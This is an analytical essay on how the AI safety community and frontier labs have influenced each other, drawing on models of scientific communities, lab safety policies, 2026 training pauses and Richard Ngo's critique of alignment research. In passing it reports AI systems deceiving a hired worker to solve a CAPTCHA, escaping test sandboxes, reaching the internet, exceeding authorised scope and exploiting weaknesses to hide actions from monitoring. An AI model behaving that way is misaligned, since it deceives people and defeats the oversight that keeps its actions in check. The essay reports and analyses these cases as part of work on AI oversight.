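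In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled a research community that included a researcher who could not be persuaded. They concluded that one such person can prevent an otherwise honest community from ever settling on the truth. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) explain in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that this researcher's experiments have different odds of success from everyone else's and tend to favour the worse option. Her colleagues take her results at face value, so the results mislead them even though they reason correctly.

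Holman and Bruner's paper explores two remedies, one of which is to let researchers choose whom to trust. According to Weatherall and colleagues, honest researchers also do better in this model when they are closely connected to one another. Large experiments help if researchers can ignore results that look too unlikely, because a biased source is easier to spot when chance explains less of the variation. The testing of AI models shares some features with the medical research that Holman and Bruner had in mind. An evaluator whose tests consistently make a lab's models look safer or more dangerous than they are could mislead other researchers.

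### Industrial selection

The community can also become biased even if no researcher is biased. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes drugs that doctors once prescribed for irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias). Arrhythmias came before most heart attacks, so doctors reasoned that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks.

Researchers disagreed about how to test this idea. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to treat only high-risk patients and measure whether the drugs prevented deaths, which took years and was expensive. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second kind of research. The researchers they supported published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among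 scientists with no industry money. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989, a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens or possibly hundreds of thousands of deaths. The James Lind Library, a website on the history of testing medical treatments, also blames small trials for hiding the danger by measuring heartbeats instead of deaths.

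Holman and Bruner argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he received industry money, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. This is good evidence that the money didn't corrupt those researchers, but it doesn't rule out an effect on others. Winkle's colleagues would also have learned from his cancelled contracts that a critical finding could lose them contracts too.

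To test whether selection alone could be enough, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whose beliefs the funding could not affect. The researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug has a success rate of 45%, lower than the 50% without treatment, but each researcher's method makes both options look somewhat better or worse than they are. Each researcher starts by running between 50 and 100 trials per round. In each round, there is a 2% chance that a newcomer replaces one of the researchers. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

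The company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. If a researcher who runs 75 trials a round receives funding for 20 more, she becomes about 27% more likely to train the newcomer than a colleague who still runs 75. With 100 extra trials, she becomes more than twice as likely. Her extra results also influence her colleagues' beliefs.

Even modest industry funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the chance further. If everyone used the same method, funding had no such effect because the company had no methods to choose between. But having a variety of methods also did harm without industry funding, because a misleading method sometimes spread through the community by chance.

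Holman and Bruner then added an independent public funder to their model. When it supported the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse, because company money had helped make some of them productive. The community did much better when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. Donors who hope to balance lab money by backing the safety researchers with the most impressive publication records could face the same problem. If access to a lab's models and computing helped produce those records, the donors would be strengthening the lab's choice of methods.

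Something similar could happen in AI safety if labs preferred quick tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests over long studies of what it does in real use. Researchers who sincerely favoured quick tests would get more access, publish more and train more newcomers. A donor who wanted alarming results could have the same effect by supporting people whose methods tend to find danger. Showing that either has happened would require records of which methods researchers used before they received access or support, and of which applicants were turned down.

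### Passing on only the convenient results

A company can mislead people without influencing research. Weatherall and colleagues modelled the methods that American tobacco companies used from the 1950s to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. One was selective sharing. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised independent research favourable to the industry.

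In one model, honest scientists test an option that is slightly better than the alternative. Policymakers, who do no research of their own, hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every result and, without faking any, passes on only those that favour the worse option. In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed on the better option while the policymakers became almost certain that the worse one was better.

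The propagandist can share real studies whose results are misleading by chance. Suppose 20 scientists each run 10 trials of a treatment that works 55% of the time, to find out whether it beats one that works 50% of the time. In about 26% of these studies, the better treatment will succeed fewer than five times and look worse, so the propagandist will have around five misleading studies to share in every round. The proportion falls to about 13% with 100 trials per study, and to below 0.1% with 1,000.

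A policymaker who knows that the new treatment's success rate is either 55% or 45% can use Bayes' rule to weigh the results she receives. With 10 trials per study, she would need to hear directly from about 16 of the 20 scientists, on average, to cancel out the propagandist. This assumes that she counts twice any study that reaches her from both a scientist and the propagandist, as policymakers do in the main version of the model. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist was weaker but could still mislead people.

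Selective sharing by a propagandist often becomes more effective when there are more scientists. A busy policymaker still listens to only a few of them, while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate also helps the propagandist when the results he shares outweigh those the policymaker hears directly from scientists. Larger studies protect policymakers better, and so does consulting more scientists.

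The tobacco companies also paid for research and published only what suited them, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials does best to run 1,000 studies of one trial each. With a treatment that works 55% of the time, he could publish about 450 failures and hide the successes. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly give him nothing useful to publish. Selective sharing is often a better strategy than biased production because it costs less and is harder to detect.

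Well-meaning people can have a milder version of the same effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who shared one result supporting each side every round, and made her the policymakers' only source. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if she had shared two results at random. A newsletter that always pairs one reassuring AI safety result with one alarming result could similarly slow its readers' learning.

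An AI lab could use either method, by highlighting reassuring outside papers or by publishing only the most reassuring of its own test results. A campaign group could do the same with alarming findings. Hearing from more researchers would help less if they all depended on test results the lab had chosen to give them, because their reports would all reflect the same selection.

Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't prove what tobacco companies achieved. They combine their model with historical research based on documents that became public through lawsuits. A similar case against an AI lab or a campaign group would require comparing the results it shared with all the results it had.

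### What the models leave out

The averaging models give each group a single opinion, although even the heads of labs disagree widely about the risk. They also assume that people say what they believe, so they can't distinguish a researcher who hides her criticism from one who is no longer critical. And they don't represent power. A lab could keep its estimate at 5% and still adopt a safeguard that outsiders recommend, or it could come to share the community's estimate and still release a risky model because a rival is about to release one.

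The simple versions also keep the influence weights fixed, although trust can change quickly after a scandal, an accident or a forecast that comes true. If a lab dismisses safety researchers, outsiders might put less weight on its reassurances and more on a competitor's.

The network models include evidence, but their results can depend on the chosen settings. Zollman found that researchers who communicate less can do better, because they don't all give up on a good idea at once. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that this holds only when the problem is hard, for example because the two options are nearly equally good. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between networks and belief complex and finds only a few general lessons. The models are most useful for showing that something could happen and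 what evidence would reveal it.

### How to estimate the weights

Surveys that follow the same people over time would provide the most direct data. If labs moved from 5% to 6.25% in a year while the community moved from 30% to 25%, dividing each movement by the original 25-point gap would give the weights of 0.05 and 0.20 from the first example. But new evidence that worried lab staff and reassured the community could have produced the same figures, so researchers would also need a comparison group that had seen the same evidence but had little contact with the other side.

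Anchoring is harder to detect. Suppose the labs moved only to 5.625% in the first year. They could have a weight of 0.05 and be half anchored, or have a weight of 0.025 and no anchor. If the community was at 25% by then, the labs would reach about 5.8% in the second year if half anchored, or 6.1% with no anchor. A survey would have to be extremely precise to detect that 0.3-point difference.

Another approach is to ask people how much they rely on others. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes an experiment by Friedkin and Johnsen in which people divided a set of chips between themselves and their peers to show how much influence each had. Safety researchers could do the same for lab staff, outside colleagues and funders, although they may not know who influences them or may not want to admit it. Citations and joint papers are easier to collect,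 but a researcher can cite a lab's paper to disagree with it.

To measure selection, the surveys would need to follow people from before they joined a lab until after they left, and include rejected applicants and people who gave up on the field. In the hiring example, estimates from before anyone was hired would show that the 8.3-point difference between lab staff and outsiders already existed.

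## What have safety researchers changed at the labs?

### Founding the labs

People who worried about advanced AI helped start the companies that now build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference organised by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

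*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early paper in the field, set out practical research questions about accidents in AI systems. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, later worked at OpenAI. Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the case for taking part. He writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. If so, it matters a lot whether careful people run the labs.

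Critics reply that the community started the race it feared. Its warnings convinced ambitious people that superintelligent machines were possible and important, and each lab that set out to be more careful than the last became another competitor. In 2023 Sam Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a fierce critic of the labs, had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was provoking an opponent, so his remark isn't a careful historical account, but he was in a good position to know why he started OpenAI.

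The dispute depends on what would have happened without the safety community's involvement. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had the money and computers to scale it up, so some company would probably have built systems like today's anyway. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its rivals to move faster, so the safety community may well have brought the race forward by helping OpenAI. The community could also have made the leading labs more cautious than the companies that would otherwise have led.

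Having people inside a lab didn't guarantee control of it. Fortune reports that three directors who focused on the safety of very capable AI lost their seats when Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo told the magazine that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks also faced a "chilling effect," and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

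### Capability thresholds and the pledge to pause

The norm of setting capability thresholds is easier to trace from outside the labs to inside them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, that a model should not pass until its developer has certain safeguards in place. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, developed the idea with the labs. When he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the host said ARC had been working with the big labs to identify when models would be too unsafe to keep scaling. ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

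Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, the company committed to testing its models as they grew more capable and to strengthening protection against theft and misuse when a model reached a capability threshold. If the protection wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause. In its announcement, the company credited ARC's evaluators with originating the framework that inspired the policy. This is unusually direct evidence of outside influence, although ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, already knew Anthropic's founders.

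OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Governments then helped spread the norm. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework but lets each company choose its own thresholds. The labs also had their own reasons to like the idea, since a threshold lets a lab continue development for now and a voluntary policy can make stricter regulation seem less urgent.

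In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the pledge to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would be less able to study the most capable models. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

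Critics concluded that the pledge had lasted only while it was easy to keep. They argue that AI companies promise demanding precautions for later, then withdraw the promises when it is time to act on them. They also cite the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team but reportedly never provided.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one lab could give another the lead. But the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise that lapses when rivals are close gives little assurance, because close competition tempts labs to cut corners. Outside researchers persuaded Anthropic to adopt thresholds, and the idea survived in other labs' policies and in law. But the researchers could not make Anthropic keep the pledge that might have forced it to pause.

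### Outside tests and system cards

A system card is a document a lab publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 included ARC's tests of whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire money or computing power. In one exercise, the model got a worker on an online jobs site to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. ARC judged that these early versions couldn't yet survive and spread on their own, but it had not tested the final model.

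OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 described tests by another outside group, Apollo Research, for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. By 2026, METR was reading a model's raw chain of thought in its evaluations. Researchers had changed what labs test for and what they tell the public, but a published test doesn't show that anyone would have held back a model because of the results.

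Better evidence comes from a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI earlier in 2026 and reported on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that they found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If OpenAI's account is accurate, outsiders found faults that its own staff had missed or left in place, and the company fixed them.

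### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of Western AI labs, some of them senior, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development and closer oversight. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

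*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the consensus came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His resignation may have prompted the timing, but it isn't a full explanation. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September that his company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. That work probably began before Coxon's warning, and the employees' letter and the July attack on Hugging Face came even earlier.

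The endorsements have not yet produced a law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, found no new legislation and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. The White House accord of September is voluntary, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

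Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed five principles for federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that they would require labs to assess risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. Amodei also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before each further step.

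David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He said that big labs could absorb the fixed costs while companies making small custom models could not. His argument applies Stigler's theory to AI. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Sacks has identified a motive, but the labs could benefit from the rules and still be right about the danger.

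Other critics think Amodei has conceded too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development. He calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country won't be enough. Amodei still holds that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The community has persuaded the heads of labs to ask for limits on speed, but not to support the pause that many of its members prefer.

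### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's first essay, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board. The foundation controls the company, OpenAI Group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said that he would be a director of both, but according to the foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs.

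On paper, the committee has broad power to oversee safety and security across OpenAI. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, it can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making any material change to that authority. The foundation can also replace the company's directors at any time. OpenAI made governance commitments like these while the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing its restructuring, so governments deserve part of the credit for the committee's power.

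Some safety researchers doubt that the committee's power to stop a release would hold in a crisis. OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, and he was back within days. Most directors also sit on both boards. Another objection is that much of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, so stopping its release could come too late. The committee can also require other safety measures, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would use that power against management during an expensive training run.

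Christiano is still a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. In that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses an experienced evaluator's help with every lab's models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He argued that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and that progress could then become extremely fast because better systems would build still better ones. He also argued that labs train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.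 He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his appointment was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By November his estimate had risen. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless labs slowed down. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that if people recklessly built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the odds of a takeover would be like a coin flip,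 but this was not his overall forecast.

Richard Ngo objected to Christiano's appointment to the board and resigned his membership of Constellation over it, because he sees Christiano as the biggest single influence on Constellation's strategy. He thinks AI companies captured much of the safety community over the past decade, and that the community can't reliably do good until it learns to deal with adversaries and to speak honestly about those companies. In Ngo's view, joining the board committed Christiano to not doing so. Ngo also said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with less integrity. Ngo had worked at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he left because he found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

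There is now some evidence on the prediction implied by Ngo's charge. Two months after his appointment, Christiano said that labs should immediately stop improving their training algorithms because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He thought that fixing the problem would take months, perhaps a year. This is blunt public criticism of a company whose safety he helps to oversee. His estimate of the risk of AI takeover has also gone up since he joined, whereas motivated reasoning in OpenAI's favour would be more likely to push it down.

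It only partly answers Ngo. Talk of imminent superintelligence can make a lab's products sound impressive, and Christiano spoke as a private citizen about faults that OpenAI shared with a rival. He also appears to have softened the tone of his September statement because he was now a director, which would be mild and openly admitted self-censorship. Other researchers questioned him about a non-disparagement agreement from his earlier time at OpenAI. The harder case would come if the committee failed to stop a decision he thought dangerous and he had to choose between resigning publicly and keeping quiet.

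A simpler objection to his position comes from Wilkins (2026), who argues in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* that someone who expects such dangers undermines his own warnings by sitting on OpenAI's board. But a person can fear a risky activity and still oversee it, as an inspector at a nuclear plant might. Whether the seat is worth having depends on whether he can change what OpenAI does, and there is little public evidence so far that he can. One defence of the appointment is that some researchers should join powerful institutions, even if this weakens their public voice somewhat, while others stay independent. Sceptics question why researchers should have to choose between the two.

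### Do labs adopt only cheap safety measures?

Some critics accept that many lab employees sincerely care about safety, but argue that a lab will abandon or weaken any safety measure that seriously threatens its progress. On this view, research teams, system cards and published policies survive because they barely slow the lab down and they improve its reputation.

Delays are a better test of the claim than spending, since a rich company can spend a lot on safety without falling behind. A researcher at OpenAI who partly agrees with the critics has argued that taking 5% of a lab's computing power hurts its progress much less than slowing everything by 5%. The delays of 2026 are therefore the most useful cases.

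| Decision | Time lost | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Two weeks | Safety work after its agents escaped a test environment |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
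| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Incidents prompted both of OpenAI's pauses. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

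A lab that can't contain its own agents has good commercial reasons to pause, whatever safety researchers say. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These pauses therefore show that OpenAI will accept a delay after something goes wrong, but they are little evidence of whether an argument alone could have led to one.

The shelved release is stronger evidence of the researchers' influence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests, not an accident. Safety researchers have long worried about models that go beyond what people authorise, and labs test for this partly because of their work. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

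Anthropic's delay is the hardest case for the critics to explain. Amodei says that no incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is substantial when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, while an 11-day pause would be about an eighth. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving over 100 more employees. It probably lost less progress than these figures suggest, since Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay.

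Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough, and it kept releasing new products during the autumn. But the article accepts that the company did delay something, because the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It also notes that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei said that the company probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result.

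These delays count against the claim that labs accept only trivial costs, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that labs accept costs only when doing so also serves them. Anthropic delayed partly to prevent the theft of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which are among its most valuable property. OpenAI also said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. That looks expensive, but a company dealing with a series of escapes might have struggled to sell its shares anyway.

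Critics have also suggested judging a lab's sincerity by whether it supports laws that would make its voluntary commitments binding. Amodei's November proposals nearly pass this test because they would make both Anthropic and its rivals wait, but Wiblin's criticism of Anthropic's draft federal bill counts against Anthropic. A lab also risks little by supporting a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so the test will be more informative once a bill has a serious chance.

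It is hard to say who caused Anthropic's delay. Christiano's call for labs to stop until their security improved came too late to be the cause, because he made it in November and the company had disclosed the delay in October. Anthropic's own staff are more likely to have influenced the decision. Ya Libnan's repost cites reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The US government did not demand the delay, and President Trump had pushed back against calls for a slowdown. Investors could have pressed for better security before buying shares, but they could equally have wanted faster progress.

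Outside researchers may still have influenced all four decisions indirectly, by designing tests, training people who joined the labs and making it normal to discuss a pause. This influence is harder to establish than the effect of an incident with a known date. Comparing how labs respond to similar incidents could help reveal it. If labs with many safety researchers and close ties to outside evaluators stopped sooner or for longer than labs with few, the community's influence would be a better explanation than the incidents alone. The comparison would need to account for each lab's lead over its rivals, since a lab that is far ahead risks less by waiting.

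## What have the labs changed in safety research?

The labs have also changed the safety researchers who joined them. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made AI models more powerful. He thinks the term "alignment", which means getting an AI system to do what people intend, came to include developing the labs' products. His essay draws on published papers, two books about the labs and his own memories, and he counts himself among the people who went wrong.

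### How alignment research came to include product work

According to Ngo, many safety researchers wanted to advance safety faster than capabilities (the general abilities of AI models), so they justified their projects by asking whether each one would leave the world slightly better off than if they hadn't done it. Answering that requires guessing what everyone else would have done, and many guesses are plausible. Someone who already wanted an exciting job at a lab could settle on the guess that favoured taking it.

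Ngo's main example is the overhang, a stock of unused potential such as computer chips not yet used for large training runs. If a developer suddenly used the whole stock, AI might advance dangerously fast, so some researchers thought it safer to use it up early. Ngo says people used this argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. He remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have added to that overhang.

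A commenter on Ngo's essay defended the overhang argument. On the commenter's reading, dangerous AI will arrive sooner but improve more slowly once it arrives, because there will be fewer chips to run it on. Governments and researchers would then have more months to study nearly dangerous systems. The commenter conceded that impressive early systems might also attract more investment in chips, which would undermine the argument.

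Ngo says safety researchers did not challenge weak justifications in public because they were too afraid of criticising powerful people and too ready to assume good faith. He found no public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano from Christiano's time there, and he thinks this silence let Christiano's reputation count in favour of the company's strategy. Ngo says he did no better. He recently reread an old forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

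A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, described more formal pressure. In the years after 2018, staff guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Relaxing this rule took months of internal argument. This account is one person's recollection, and it places the resistance in the middle layers of the organisation, not at the top.

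Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intended can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has harmed the world, because he doesn't trust himself to calculate it. He wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions rest on and sometimes to give up prestige. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, replied that the field gives almost no credit for restraint.

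### The evidence from three labs

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to build much larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo cites, reports Amodei saying in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, supported this strategy. Christiano opposed it internally, as Ngo understands it.

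By 2021 John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, which let language models browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that models that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied to Ngo that this had obviously been a poor safety argument and that they had said so to the people involved. The project went ahead anyway, and ChatGPT later inherited much of its code.

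DeepMind's senior scientists thought AI would need to learn in simulated worlds and paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. According to Ngo, this changed when Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and argued that language was enough. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and presented as an improvement in alignment. Sparrow contributed to Gemini, now Google's main AI model.

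Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ngo finds it hard to believe that this was their motive, since alignment researchers at all three labs later applied reinforcement learning to language models. That is weak evidence of insincerity, because someone could honestly think that a little reinforcement learning on top of a language model is safer than an agent that learns everything that way.

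"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", Anthropic's first paper, argued that researchers had previously lacked capable, general-purpose systems to study, and that they could now tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align, and that this assistant was the predecessor of Claude, the company's commercial product. He also thinks that Anthropic's work on "harmlessness" owed a lot to political correctness and helped create a subfield that protects companies' brands. He does credit Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

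Ngo has withdrawn his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author, and that he was still puzzled that a paper could appear against its team leader's wishes. Much of his other evidence has the same limitation, because he can show what researchers built and how they defended it but usually has to infer their motives.

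Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, replied to Ngo. He agreed that alignment research had often made AI products more valuable, but he thinks this is basically inevitable because many of the most visible faults in those products are alignment faults. A chatbot that ignores its instructions, for example, is both badly aligned and hard to sell. Marks therefore wants the commercial boost weighed against the safety benefits. He says Ngo treats those benefits as close to zero without showing that they are. He added that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he would have reason to change his own work if those choices were shown to have made things worse.

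*Safetywashing* examined whether scores on tests meant to measure AI safety rise with models' general ability. A co-author reported in the comments on Ngo's essay that scores on about half of the tests rose closely with general ability, including tests of how well a model matches human preferences. A lab could therefore report progress on such tests just by building a more capable model.

Another commenter doubted that prestige explained as much as Ngo thinks, since Christiano and a colleague, Jacob Hilton, left OpenAI to do theoretical research at ARC, Christiano's small non-profit. Ngo answered that a few years at a lab bring most of the rewards, so it isn't surprising when people leave. But if his explanation fits both staying and leaving, researchers' career choices are weak evidence for or against it.

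### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the most disputed example of safety research that became part of a product. A newly trained language model only predicts how a text is likely to continue, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate good answers written by people, which is called supervised learning. For RLHF, people then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The usual formula connecting scores with preferences is:

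probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so too much of this training will lead the language model to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers limit this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

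Safety researchers developed the method because nobody can write in code everything that people want from an AI system. Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and Shane Legg were among the researchers who introduced this form of it in a 2017 paper. Christiano, Leike and Irving justified such work as a step towards scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. In one proposal for this, called debate, two AI models argue in front of a human judge.

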